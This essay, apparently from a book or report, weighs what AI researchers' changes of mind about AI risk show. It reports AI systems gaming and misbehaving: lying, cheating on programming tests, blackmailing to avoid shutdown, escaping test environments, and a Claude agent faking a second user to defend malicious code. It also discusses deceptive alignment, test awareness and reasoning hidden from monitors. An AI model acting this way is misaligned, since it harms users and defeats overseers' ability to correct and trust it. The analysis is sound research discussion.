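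Much of the evidence about timing reached Hinton and Bengio at the same time, through ChatGPT and GPT-4. They are also old friends, and Pomeroy and Whiting describe both Hinton and LeCun as mentors to Bengio. Bengio credits a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge in May 2023 for his explanation of why human-level AI would quickly become superhuman, so the two men rely on the same argument on that point. In October 2026 they and about 400 other scientists signed an open letter asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models capable of hacking. The signatures show that they agree but give no new reason to think either is right.

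Yet neither simply followed the other. Bengio was already moving toward concern during the winter, and in March 2023, before Hinton went public, he signed an open letter calling for a pause. Each had evidence from his own laboratory. Hinton had failed to make brainlike learning work in large networks, and Bengio was developing a method that he thought might supply the reasoning AI models lacked. They also favour different remedies. Bengio wants a core system with no goals, while Hinton says in One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* that the only hope is a superintelligent AI that is benevolent. Friendship can't fully explain their shift, because LeCun belonged to the same circle and saw the same models but stayed sceptical.

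Their agreement on timing therefore counts as more than one opinion but less than two. It can also raise a reader's estimate of AI risk by only a limited amount. The reader whose 10 percent estimate included a 50 percent chance that very capable AI arrives this century would raise it to only 20 percent if Hinton and Bengio made her certain of that arrival. An early arrival would also leave less time to work on safety, so she might raise her figures for unintended goals and failed containment as well. But she would need separate arguments for that, and neither man had much special evidence on those questions in 2023.

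Even as evidence about timing, their change of mind is less useful to her now than it was in 2023. People learned from it then that two experts had seen something in the new models that others might have missed. By the end of 2026, anyone could look at more than three years of further progress that neither expert had seen when he changed his mind.

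## Researchers who became more optimistic about alignment

GPT-4 alarmed Hinton and Bengio because it was cleverer than they had expected, but it reassured some people who had worried about AI for longer because it was also better behaved than they had expected. Both reactions can be reasonable, since a model's cleverness is mainly evidence about how soon powerful AI will arrive, while its behaviour is evidence about its goals.

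How much weight the reassured deserve depends on where they started. A lifelong optimist and a converted one can write the same essay.

### Who changed their mind

David Dalrymple's case is the clearest, because he gave figures before and after he changed his mind. Transformer reports that his new estimate of 5–8 percent assumes no further progress on alignment, and that he finds current models more aligned than he expected. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, quit his job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. His career suggests that he once took the problem seriously, and his resignation suggests that he holds his new view firmly.

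Alex Turner's earlier work helped make the case for concern. The podcast AXRP (2021) interviewed him about his research on "power", which it introduced as a way to judge how likely AI takeover scenarios are and how to prevent them. In a simple example of the idea, a robot can turn left into a single room or right into a corridor with three. If each of the four rooms is equally likely to be its goal, turning right is best for three goals out of four. If the room on the left represents being switched off, the robot has a reason to avoid it under most goals.

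That reasoning describes the best way to reach a goal, but it doesn't show that training produces a system that pursues goals this way, and Turner came to doubt several arguments that it would. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he found too little evidence that future language models would become an existential danger unless someone prompted them to do large-scale tasks. He still worried about people deliberately building agents, misuse by states and concentration of power. He therefore changed his mind more about whether AI would pursue goals unprompted than about AI in general. His starting view is less certain than Dalrymple's, because people can study a danger without thinking it likely.

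A forum writer describes a broader change of mind, saying they stopped believing in both deceptive alignment and AI risk generally. In deceptive alignment, an AI system behaves well in training only to protect different goals that it will pursue later. The account relies on the writer's memory of their earlier views.

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose are prominent optimists, but there is no clear record that either was once more worried. Pope put the chance of doom at around 5 percent in a 2023 reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Later that year, *AI is easy to control*, an essay he wrote with Belrose, put the risk at 1 percent. Even if the joint figure reflects a change in Pope's view, he moved from one low estimate to a lower one. Their arguments matter because they influenced other people, but their optimism does not deserve extra weight as a change of mind.

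Some researchers have changed their minds about AI in ways that don't amount to optimism about alignment. *How my views on AI(S) have changed over the last 5.5 years* describes how a researcher abandoned the outlook of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works. The researcher now expects a slower take-off that depends on fewer new insights, but also expects powerful AI sooner.

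### What Matthew Barnett changed his mind about

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher (not the philosopher who imagined Beth and Chad), became heavily involved in online discussions of alignment in 2019. In May 2023 he described the AI catastrophe he considered most likely, in which people would hand over their work and then all real control to AI systems, whose values would drift until they stopped obeying people. He thought this was somewhat likely and very bad, though he didn't put the probability above 50 percent. By April 2024 he expected alignment to be "somewhat easy". In 2025 he co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy.

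His conversion is less complete than it looks, because he has changed his opinion of the future he predicts more than the prediction itself. Later in 2023 he still expected competition to leave AI systems in effective control of the world. He has since explained that he objects to AI taking power by force, but thinks a peaceful transfer through law and trade would probably be good or at least neutral. He also thinks that AI systems with values unlike ours would matter morally about as much as people do.

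Strictly defined, AI risk includes any permanent loss of human control, even a peaceful one. Barnett's estimate of this risk may therefore be fairly high, and may never have fallen much. He says his views have changed on many questions, but that critics overestimate how much.

In later comments, Barnett put the probability that all intelligent life goes extinct this century at around 1 percent. This estimate is easy to misread because he counted AI systems as intelligent life, so it excludes outcomes in which humans die out but AI systems survive.

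Barnett seems to have become more optimistic about how hard alignment is. He has written that building safe general AI might be "easier than we thought", and the "we" suggests he once expected it to be harder.

### What language models know about human values

Older arguments for concern often featured a machine that did exactly what someone asked. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, a man wishes for his mother to be far from the centre of a burning building, and a genie grants the wish without keeping her alive. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic depiction of AI.

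Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that people who had taken seriously stories about an AI flooding a room should now think alignment easier than before, because GPT-4 would not have done that. He separated two tasks. Developers have to specify what people value, in a form that a computer can use to score any outcome, and they have to make an AI system care about that score. GPT-4 could usually tell good outcomes from bad ones when asked, about as well as an ordinary person, so Barnett concluded that the first task was well on the way to a solution.

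Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger replied that they had always expected a clever AI to understand human values and had doubted only that it would care about them. Barnett agreed that they had never thought understanding was the obstacle, and he didn't claim that GPT-4 cared. But he complained that their earlier writing had also treated specifying those values as a hard problem. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to handle language so well so early.

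The two sides disagree more about what people used to believe than about GPT-4, and those earlier beliefs affect how much GPT-4 should change anyone's estimate of the risk. Suppose that in 2019 a researcher gave a 40 percent chance that nobody could specify human values, and a separate 50 percent chance that an AI system wouldn't care about them even if somebody did. Her chance of at least one failure would have been 1 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 70 percent. If GPT-4 convinced her that specification was solved, her estimate should fall to 50 percent. A colleague who had always assumed that human values could be specified would have started at 50 percent and should stay there. Some researchers were in roughly that position, including Paul Christiano, who by 2017 expected training on human ratings to work fairly well for language models.

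Scoring outcomes as well as an ordinary person does may also be too low a standard. Suppose an AI system scores 100,000 plans for cutting a hospital's costs by how much people would approve of them, and it gets one plan in a thousand badly wrong. That leaves a hundred plans with the wrong score. Any harmful plan with a very high score rises to the top of the list, so the top-ranked plan could easily be one of these mistakes. Barnett considers it unreasonable to demand more than human-level judgement, and says that MIRI didn't do so in its early essays. He may be right about the essays, but a powerful system could still fail in this way.

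Barnett's later case for optimism is based on how GPT-4 behaved over dozens of hours of testing. It reasoned sensibly about moral thought experiments too strange to have appeared in its training data. He accepts that it could be hiding its real motives, but thinks the simpler explanation is that good behaviour carries over to new situations, like other things models learn.

To get from GPT-4 to systems smarter than people, he relies on the idea that judging an answer is usually easier than producing one. People could check a system slightly smarter than themselves, then use it to check the next one, and so on. A commenter objected that researchers had tried something similar in experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation, which train a stronger model on a weaker model's judgements. Using a chain of intermediate models helped with chess puzzles, but not with predicting which ChatGPT answers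 people would prefer. The commenter thought a chain might work if every model in it reasoned carefully about what better-informed people would want, but doubted that GPT-4 did. The models in the experiments were much weaker than today's, so the result shows only that such a chain can fail.

### How much influence training gives developers

Yudkowsky has often compared training an AI system to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had many children, yet people invented contraception and ice cream because they wanted pleasures that were once tied to survival but no longer are. Pope replied that evolution could not correct this because it shaped brains only indirectly, through genes, and could not select against a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed. Developers, he argued, can see what a model does and train it directly to behave differently.

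He and Belrose extended the point in their joint essay. They argued that developers have far more influence over a network than any parent or teacher has over a child, because they can read and change every weight, decide everything the network sees, and wipe its memory before rerunning an experiment. They also argued that training would tend to remove a secret plan to harm people, because the parts of the network that maintained the plan could be doing something more useful for the task.

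Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, answered that these claims fit language models but might not fit whatever comes after them. Steven Byrnes studies the safety of AI that works more like a brain, and he expects the most powerful systems to be of that kind. Controlling what such a system sees would give limited control over what it thinks, since a person can work out something important about physics without seeing anything new. The system would also keep learning while in use, so a safety test might no longer apply after it had learned something new. Byrnes added that people can keep a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it.

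Byrnes found many of the optimists' claims plausible for systems trained like the language models of 2023, and asked only that Pope and Belrose disown their essay if future AI was trained differently. Belrose refused, saying the arguments hold for almost any system that developers can adjust from the inside. The models of 2023 learned mostly by imitating human text, with light adjustment afterwards. The disagreement has since partly narrowed in Byrnes's favour, because reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for getting results, now plays a much larger part in training.

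Byrnes would remain pessimistic even if alignment turned out to be technically easy, because some people would still skip the safe method and build an AI system that strongly pursued a goal such as making money or winning a war. The optimists' argument doesn't address this problem, since reckless developers could use the same tools as careful ones to shape a model's behaviour.

### Whether training would produce a deceiver

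One argument for expecting deceptive alignment is based on counting the goals a system might have. Suppose there are a thousand such goals when training ends, and only one is the goal its developers want. Each of the other 999 would give a shrewd system a reason to behave well until its release, so the system would behave the same in training whichever goal it had. If every goal is equally likely, the system is almost certainly deceptive.

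Belrose rejects the last step, arguing that nothing justifies treating the goals as equally likely. Developers try hard to train models to behave well, and people wrote nearly all the text that models learn from, so it is "dripping with human values and concepts". Belrose puts the risk from a technical failure of alignment at 1–2 percent.

This is a good answer to the counting argument, but a reader pointed out that it addresses only one argument for deception. Another is that training itself might favour scheming systems over honest ones. Belrose saw no need to respond to that without a concrete account of how it would happen.

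The forum writer who stopped expecting deceptive alignment did so for a different reason, believing that good values are simpler than people think. The writer estimates that the programs for an aligned system and a deceptive one differ in length by only tens or hundreds of bits. Even that difference may matter a lot. In the standard mathematical treatment of simplicity, each extra bit halves a program's prior probability, so a program that is ten bits longer starts out about a thousand times less likely. If the aligned program were the longer one, training examples couldn't make up the difference, because the deceptive program would behave equally well on all of them. Belrose doubts that neural networks favour simplicity in this sense. Both think deception is unlikely, but they can't simply combine their arguments.

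Barnett doubts the danger because he thinks no single AI system will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. In his view, even systems with bad goals would therefore do better by getting jobs and campaigning for legal rights. One sympathetic commenter agreed that a sudden global takeover was unlikely but still wanted serious precautions against it. The argument is weaker if many systems can act together. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, and according to Hinton they worked out how to collaborate.

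### Jan Leike's growing confidence

Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, has been optimistic about alignment since at least 2022. Leike (2026) wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that he had never been more optimistic, and in the essay's subtitle that the problem "increasingly looks solvable".

Leike's optimism had wavered in 2025. Companies had begun to use much more reinforcement learning, and the resulting models behaved worse. OpenAI's o3 often lied, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on programming tests, and most of the models would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Leike was worried enough to write an internal memo, but by January 2026 he thought its concerns had not held up.

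The main evidence for Leike's renewed confidence comes from automated audits. In these, one AI model invents a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to get a second model to misbehave. A third model then grades what happened. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models also improved. After Anthropic added training material meant to prevent blackmail and similar behaviour, the rate of such behaviour in its tests fell to essentially zero. Leike's main lesson was that simple fixes work very well.

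A model might score well because it recognises a test and behaves accordingly. Leike's team looked inside Opus 4.5 for signs of this and removed a set of training data that had encouraged it. The model then became less aware of being tested and also misbehaved less. If awareness had been producing the good scores, the model would be expected to misbehave more. Leike concluded that awareness had some effect but explained little of the progress, and added that he couldn't speak for other companies' models.

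Leike acknowledges that the audits leave out the problem of aligning a superintelligence, which remains unsolved. He says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what their models produce. His team spent much of 2025 looking for ways to supervise tasks with no clear right answer and made little progress.

He thinks that instead of solving the hard problem directly, people only need to build an AI system that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it. That system can then work on the rest. Claude already writes almost all of his team's research code and reads most of its transcripts. In an informal poll, managers said they would give up 10–25 percent of their staff to keep their AI tools.

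A commenter worried that AI models doing research would all make the same mistakes. If three human reviewers work independently and each has a 20 percent chance of missing a flaw in an experiment, all three will miss it less than 1 percent of the time. Three copies of one model that share a blind spot could all miss it 20 percent of the time. The commenter added that every stage of research involves small judgements, from writing code to choosing what to plot, so nobody could separate them out for a person to check. The same concern applies to audits in which AI models act as both examiner and judge.

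As a witness, Leike is more like Ines than Walter, but in the opposite direction. Suppose someone in his position would write such an essay with probability 0.9 if alignment is manageable and 0.6 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which would raise a reader's probability that alignment is manageable from 50 percent to 60 percent. The memo is a reason not to set the ratio lower, because it shows that bad results can worry him. The audits are better evidence than his optimism, and a reader who studies them has little reason to adjust further for it.

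### Why Evan Hubinger still expects the hard part

Two months earlier, Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, had looked at much the same models and remained very worried. He leads the team that tries to find flaws in the company's alignment work. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, called most current models "pretty well aligned". He would probably choose the values Claude 3 Opus would reach after ideal reflection over those a typical person would reach.

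Hubinger borrows a scale of difficulty from his colleague Chris Olah. Alignment might be like building a steam engine, where engineers can fix faults as they appear, or like the Apollo programme, or like one of the great unsolved problems of mathematics. Hubinger expects success if it is like the steam engine. He doesn't think current models have given much evidence that alignment is easier than Apollo, because researchers haven't yet encountered the problems that give reason to expect it to be hard.

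In early 2024 he had named three ways in which a model's goals could go wrong and given each a probability of becoming a catastrophic problem. His later essay went back to them:

| Source of bad goals | Early 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text produces a misaligned system by itself | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Later training brings out a misaligned character that the model can play | 10–15% | Researchers have met it, but only in forms they can easily detect |
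| Rewards for long-term success in the world produce a power-seeking agent | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, and barely encountered |

Only the first row has a new figure. Hubinger accepted the good news about that danger, but it was the one that had worried him least. If the other two probabilities stayed the same and the three dangers are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophic problem fell from 32–43 percent to 29–39 percent.

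The misaligned characters seen so far resemble villains from stories about AI. They resort to blackmail and often write their intentions where researchers can read them. Hubinger argues that more capable models may instead imitate their best guess at how a real superintelligence would behave, and such a character could hide much better.

His largest worry provides the concrete account of scheming that Belrose had asked for:

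1. Companies have good commercial reasons to train AI for long projects, such as running a business, and gaining money and influence helps with almost any of these.
2. Enough training of this kind turns a model into an agent that consistently pursues long-term goals.
3. Most such agents would want to keep their goals, so they would pretend to be aligned until their release.
4. Since the pretence earns full marks, training no longer corrects the goals behind it.

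Each step could fail. Training might reward honesty, or the model might keep its humanlike character. But this argument doesn't depend on all goals being equally likely, so Belrose's objection to the counting argument doesn't refute it.

Hubinger agrees with Leike that AI should take over as much alignment research as possible, but he doubts that people can leave the hard part to AI. An AI that does this research has to be aligned too, which may require solving some of the hard problems first. It might also need more time for the research than companies in a race will have.

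Leike and Hubinger agree about current models and about which problems remain unsolved, but they disagree about how much evidence the success so far provides about those problems. Their agreement on current models counts for less than two independent opinions would, because they work for the same company and study the same systems, and Leike commented on Hubinger's draft. But sharing an employer doesn't easily explain why one of them is so much more hopeful.

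### Pushback in 2026

Transformer found that some researchers outside Anthropic had the same mixture of views. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, said that methods for supervising stronger models had worked better than he expected, but that a lot would start "breaking down" once models became far superior to people. He thinks the risk from misalignment could fall to 7 percent if governments coordinated and invested heavily in safety. That estimate assumes much more effort than is being made now, so it shouldn't be compared directly with Dalrymple's.

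Garriga-Alonso is confident because he thinks developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, since progress is smooth and no new model will suddenly give its owner a decisive advantage. If he is right, the early fear that people would have only one chance to get alignment right was mistaken. But his argument depends on failures being visible, and developers could not learn from a model that hid its goals well. Stuart Russell accepts that safe AI is possible, but he estimates that companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer and expects them to fall far short without regulation.

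In March 2026 a forum writer who thought the optimists were arguing badly tried to state their case. *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* rejects Claude's niceness and ability to discuss moral philosophy as reasons for optimism, because they don't answer Hubinger's worry about long-term training. The writer is more encouraged that the first AI systems to transform the economy may be rather stupid in important ways. Many people at MIRI had doubted that such useful systems could exist without dangerous abilities. If such systems are possible, people could use them to study alignment before anything more dangerous arrives.

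Commenters replied that companies have an enormous incentive to fix the weakness in long-term planning that makes these systems safe, and that most of the risk comes from the superintelligent systems that would follow a few years later. The writer largely agreed and narrowed the claim to this: automated alignment research looks workable and important. The writer also called a 50 percent chance of doom "totally reasonable", so someone can accept the good news and still be very worried.

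Another commenter argued that some good news was to be expected whatever the actual risk, because MIRI had deliberately tried to list everything that could go wrong, and a thorough list of that kind will include many problems that never occur. People feel relieved when some of those problems fail to appear, even though a careful reader of the list would have expected this from the start. GPT-4's good manners should therefore reassure someone who had thought bad manners likely much more than someone who had read the warning as one possibility among many.

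### Employers, friends and critics

Bengio's optimism about Scientist AI deserved extra scrutiny because he had invented the method, and Leike's deserves it for a similar reason. Leike's team is responsible for making Claude aligned and built some of the tools that measure the result, and his company sells Claude. Hubinger works for the same company, but he also has some incentive to see alignment as unsolved. His essay recommends more research on interpretability and on models deliberately built to misbehave, and his own team does work of that kind.

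Garriga-Alonso's change of mind went against that interest, since it ended his reason for doing his job. This makes his sincerity hard to doubt, though it is weaker evidence that he is right. Changes of mind like his could also distort opinion in the field. If safety researchers leave when they stop worrying, those who remain will look more worried than the people who originally joined.

Barnett's critics have suggested that his views serve his company, Mechanize. He had set out his optimism about alignment a year before the company existed, which is evidence that the company didn't cause it, but owning part of an AI company may have affected what he has said since. His support for faster AI is based only partly on a low estimate of the danger. He also gives weight to people alive now, including relatives who might die before advanced AI could produce a cure, and someone could share his estimates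 and still prefer to wait.

Some of the criticism was harsh. One forum critic called Barnett and his co-founders' case for faster AI an example of the thinking that results when "smart people do evil things". A worried researcher who becomes hopeful may expect a similar reaction from people who are still worried, just as Walter might expect to lose consulting work by becoming alarmed. Speaking up anyway is a sign of sincerity in both cases, but fear of the reaction may keep other researchers from saying they have become less worried.

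Some of the optimists are also connected to one another. Turner and Pope worked together on shard theory, an account of how values form during learning, and Pope wrote *AI is easy to control* with Belrose. The forum writer who came to doubt that deceptive alignment was likely referred readers to Pope for a better version of one argument. Counting these four as independent overstates the support for optimism, much as counting Hinton and Bengio separately overstates the support for short timelines. Dalrymple's shift provides more independent support, because it came later and partly reflects how newer models behaved.

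### What the incidents of 2026 could change

Hubinger, Leike, Dalrymple and Garriga-Alonso made their statements between November 2025 and early 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and before Bengio warned in September about agents that escaped containment and tried to avoid detection. Their statements are therefore not judgments about those events, and the four researchers might not repeat them unchanged.

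The incidents affect their views differently. Leike had said that OpenAI's models were also becoming more aligned, and agents that conspire to hide their actions are evidence against that. They are weaker evidence against his results at Anthropic, which came from different models. For Hubinger, the significance depends on how the behaviour arose. He already expected people to be able to fix misconduct that they notice and can trace, but a tendency to seek power that came from training on long tasks would be the first real sign of what he fears most. Turner's doubts were about models that nobody had given a large task. The agents in July had instructions to exploit a software flaw, which makes them closer to the deliberately built agents that he had continued to worry about.

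To return to his old estimate, Dalrymple would need evidence of danger as strong as the evidence that had reassured him. A detected attack would probably be much weaker evidence, because agents with ordinary, correctable faults could also have carried it out.

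## Changing one's mind and disclosing an existing view

Within a few days in September 2026, several people who build AI systems said in public that the technology might kill everyone. Someone who starts to voice such a fear may have acquired it that week or ten years earlier, and a reader should weigh the two cases very differently. The statements alone therefore don't show that the profession was changing its mind.

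Someone who announces a new view has changed their mind only if they would have answered an anonymous survey differently a month earlier. Otherwise, they are disclosing a view they already held. Suppose Walter had really put AI risk at 20 percent for years, but told people 1 percent because alarm upsets his consulting clients. The newspaper article about him would be the same, even though new evidence had not overcome any resistance in him. In that case, a reader should weigh his announcement the way she weighs Ines's warnings.

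Confusing a change of mind with the disclosure of an existing view can lead to a large error. Three independent announcements from real converts like Walter, each with a likelihood ratio of 8, would raise a reader's probability from 10 percent to 98 percent. Three from people who had been worried all along, each with Ines's ratio of 1.19, would raise the same reader's probability to only 16 percent.

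Disclosures can still change her estimate, because she may have counted the earlier silence as reassurance. Suppose she had halved her odds of serious risk because a laboratory's chief scientist seemed calm. If she learns that he was worried the whole time and kept quiet for the company's sake, his calm was never evidence of safety. She should reverse the halving by doubling her odds, which raises her probability from 10 percent to 18 percent. This corrects her mistake about what he believed, but he hasn't made any new judgement about AI.

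### How hidden views come out together

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran studied how an opinion can be common in private and rare in public. He called misrepresenting one's own views under social pressure "preference falsification". People weigh the discomfort of pretending against what they could lose by speaking out, such as a promotion or friends. They risk less as more people speak out, so each person has a threshold, the number of others who must speak out first. Kuran used this account to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell so quickly in 1989 and why almost nobody predicted it.

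Suppose ten researchers at a laboratory all privately put AI risk at 20 percent. One will speak whatever the others do. Two will speak once two colleagues have, and the other seven need three, four, five, six, seven, eight and nine colleagues to speak first. At first only one person speaks. Then one of the two who were waiting for two colleagues gets a job offer elsewhere and now needs only one. She speaks, which makes two, so the other speaks, which makes three, and so on until all ten have spoken. An outsider counting alarmed researchers would see the number rise from one to ten, although every researcher's estimate stayed at 20 percent.

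Disclosure can also overstate agreement. Once most people have spoken, staying silent becomes awkward, so some will profess a fear they don't have and others will claim to have had it for years. Kuran also argued that people partly base their private beliefs on what they hear others say. A wave of disclosures can therefore cause real changes of mind, but these rest on shared evidence, since everyone heard the same colleagues. To tell these cases apart, an observer needs a record from before the wave, such as an old estimate or an anonymous survey.

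### Where Paul Christiano started

Paul Christiano left an unusually good record of this kind. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and then evaluated advanced models for the US government, according to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. When he issued a warning in September 2026, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) described him as having long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe.

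That description suggests the warning marked a change of mind, but commenters on Christiano's announcement disagreed about whether he had ever been an optimist. One, who had followed the field since about 2010, remembered Yudkowsky and Christiano as two leading voices. In this account, Yudkowsky thought alignment was extremely hard, while Christiano thought people had a reasonable chance of aligning systems built by ordinary methods. Another commenter replied that Christiano had never publicly made an optimistic case against those warning of the danger, and accepted only that he had been a counterweight to Yudkowsky among AI safety researchers. A third cited a 2016 essay in which Christiano was already very unhappy about the danger. In 2021, AXRP interviewed him about how advanced AI could threaten human existence.

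The figures support the people who doubted his optimism. In a list of probabilities published in April 2023, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent. He assigned 15 points of this to systems that people build and 7 to later systems that those systems build. He estimated a 46 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future in some way soon after building powerful AI, including through war or lasting dictatorship. He warned readers not to take the numbers too precisely, since he might say 33 percent one day and 66 percent another.

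His 22 percent estimate for a takeover is the one to compare with his later figures, because a takeover is close to AI risk in the strict sense. At the time, he was less worried than Yudkowsky but more worried than most people.

But he expected the danger to be some way off. In 2023 he gave very powerful AI a 15 percent chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40 percent chance by 2040, according to Patel's summary of an interview, *Paul Christiano*.

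### What he said in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release. He announced that he now saw a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He put the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three years, and said these numbers expressed his subjective belief and did not come from a precise model.

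One was that AI may soon do AI research by itself. Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers, which would find the next improvement. Christiano thought full automation could be several months or several years away, and that this loop might overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. Six months of the loop could bring more algorithmic progress than the field has made since 2017, when the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared.

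His other reason was that companies train agents with reinforcement learning, which might teach them to seek power and hide what they have done. This had long seemed possible in theory, and he thought recent incidents showed it was a real problem. Shivaune Field reports an example he gave in a November lecture. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the project's maintainer got in its way, the agent created a fake second user to argue that the code was reasonable.

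Christiano began that month's Hinton Lectures by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", according to Wells's *Driverless* (2026). He meant that AI systems would pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that no one, not even a president, could stop them. A week later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a second interview with him, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). In it, Christiano said there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies didn't slow down.

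| When | Period covered | Chance of takeover or loss of control | Assumed pace of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | No time limit | 22% | Whatever he expected |
| September 2026 | One year | 4% | Whatever he expected |
| September 2026 | Three years | 15% | Whatever he expected |
| November 2026, lecture | Three years | "something like a coin flip" | As fast as possible |
| November 2026, interview | One year | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | Whatever he expected |
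| November 2026, interview | One year | "significantly more than" 10% | Full speed, without precautions |

His view on policy had become more urgent too. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he wanted companies to stop improving their training algorithms immediately, because they couldn't protect the algorithms from theft. "Extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. If a company built something dangerous and then slowed down, a rival country could steal the methods and race ahead. Better security would take months, and he conceded that few people shared his view.

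### More risk, or the same risk sooner

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, found the world Christiano described remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016, "except for the timing". The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, also took the interview mainly as a reason to expect powerful AI sooner.

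His September figures are consistent with that reading. In 2023 he gave very powerful AI a 15 percent chance of arriving by 2030. If such AI has a 22 percent chance of taking over whenever it arrives, his implied chance of a takeover by 2030 was about 3 percent (0.15 × 0.22). By September 2026 he put the chance of a takeover by roughly the same deadline at 15 percent, five times higher. His total could still be 22 percent, with 15 points falling before September 2029 and 7 in all the years afterwards. That remainder is small, but someone might believe it if they thought the first superintelligent systems would be the hardest to survive.

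His November lecture is harder to fit into a total of 22 percent. He put the risk over three years at about 50 percent if development goes as fast as possible, and said it would still be "exceptionally high" if governments slowed it down. Even if "exceptionally high" means only 10 percent, his risk for those three years alone would stay within 22 percent only if he gave full speed a 30 percent chance or less, since 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22. If he gave full speed a 50 percent chance, the three-year risk would be 30 percent. So he probably thinks the total is higher than he did in 2023, though most of the change he has described is in timing.

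The shift in timing is large. His old 15 percent, spread over the six or so years to 2030, comes to about 2.5 percent a year. Going from that to one in three within a year requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 20, if both forecasts concern the same kind of AI. Some of that evidence was public by November, so a reader may already have taken it into account. Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, and to a finding by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities.

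New evidence may have caused the apparent rise from 4 percent in September to 10 percent in November, and a likelihood ratio of only 2.7 would have been enough. Or his estimate may not have changed. Four percent is four times 1 percent, while 10 percent is only two and a half times 4 percent, so someone who thinks in ratios could truthfully call a 4 percent risk more like 10 than 1. The headline on Constantin's report gives "about 10%", which is more precise than what he said.

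He may also have been less guarded in the interview, which he gave as a private citizen, than in the September statement, which he wrote as a new director of OpenAI's controlling non-profit. One commenter on the statement assumed that the appointment had softened its tone, while another found it stark by Christiano's own earlier standards. If the appointment did restrain him, part of the later rise came from disclosing a view he already held. He could also have been holding back in the years before, because his public comments became rarer around the time he joined the government. He has confirmed that when he left OpenAI in 2021 he signed its standard agreement, which included a promise not to disparage the company, though he disputed one account of what the agreement required.

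Christiano changed his mind about when the danger would come, but he was already concerned about it, so he is not an example of a sceptic who was persuaded.

### Jakub Pachocki's essay

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed a three-year-old view and announced a newer one in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 6 September. He traced the older view to a night in mid-2023, when an experiment convinced him that his team could scale up the training of models that reason in steps. He and a colleague stayed at the office, trying to take in that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetime and wondering how to alert people.

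Other parts of the essay depend on later evidence. Internal results had led him to strongly expect that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors. His company's main method of checking models for bad intentions was also becoming less reliable. Reasoning models write out their thoughts before they answer, and researchers can read them. OpenAI tries never to reward or punish what a model writes there, so that training gives it no direct reason to hide anything. But models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and the company has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing anything down.

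This is the most informative part of the essay, because Pachocki had committed heavily to the method. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, it hid the notes from users largely to avoid creating pressure to make them look good. A measured decline in a tool he had championed is much stronger evidence that he changed his mind than his memory of a night in 2023. The decline concerns containment, and he remained hopeful that his team could repair the tool. He also thought the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was significantly better aligned than its predecessor.

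He gave no probability of catastrophe, then or earlier, so nobody can tell how far his view shifted. An OpenAI employee quoted in a forum post, *An Alien Mind: Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, said that there had been "no shortage of this attitude" throughout their time there, and that the company's public communications hadn't shown it. The essay therefore largely corrected the impression of outsiders who had taken those communications at face value.

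### Jacob Coxon and his colleagues

Jacob Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned the same week, in a series of posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" and that some people in the industry thought AI could threaten human life by the end of the decade (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*).

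Coxon's resignation does not establish when he became afraid. He may have become alarmed during the summer, when both companies announced that their models had broken out of test environments, or he may have been worried for years and run out of patience.

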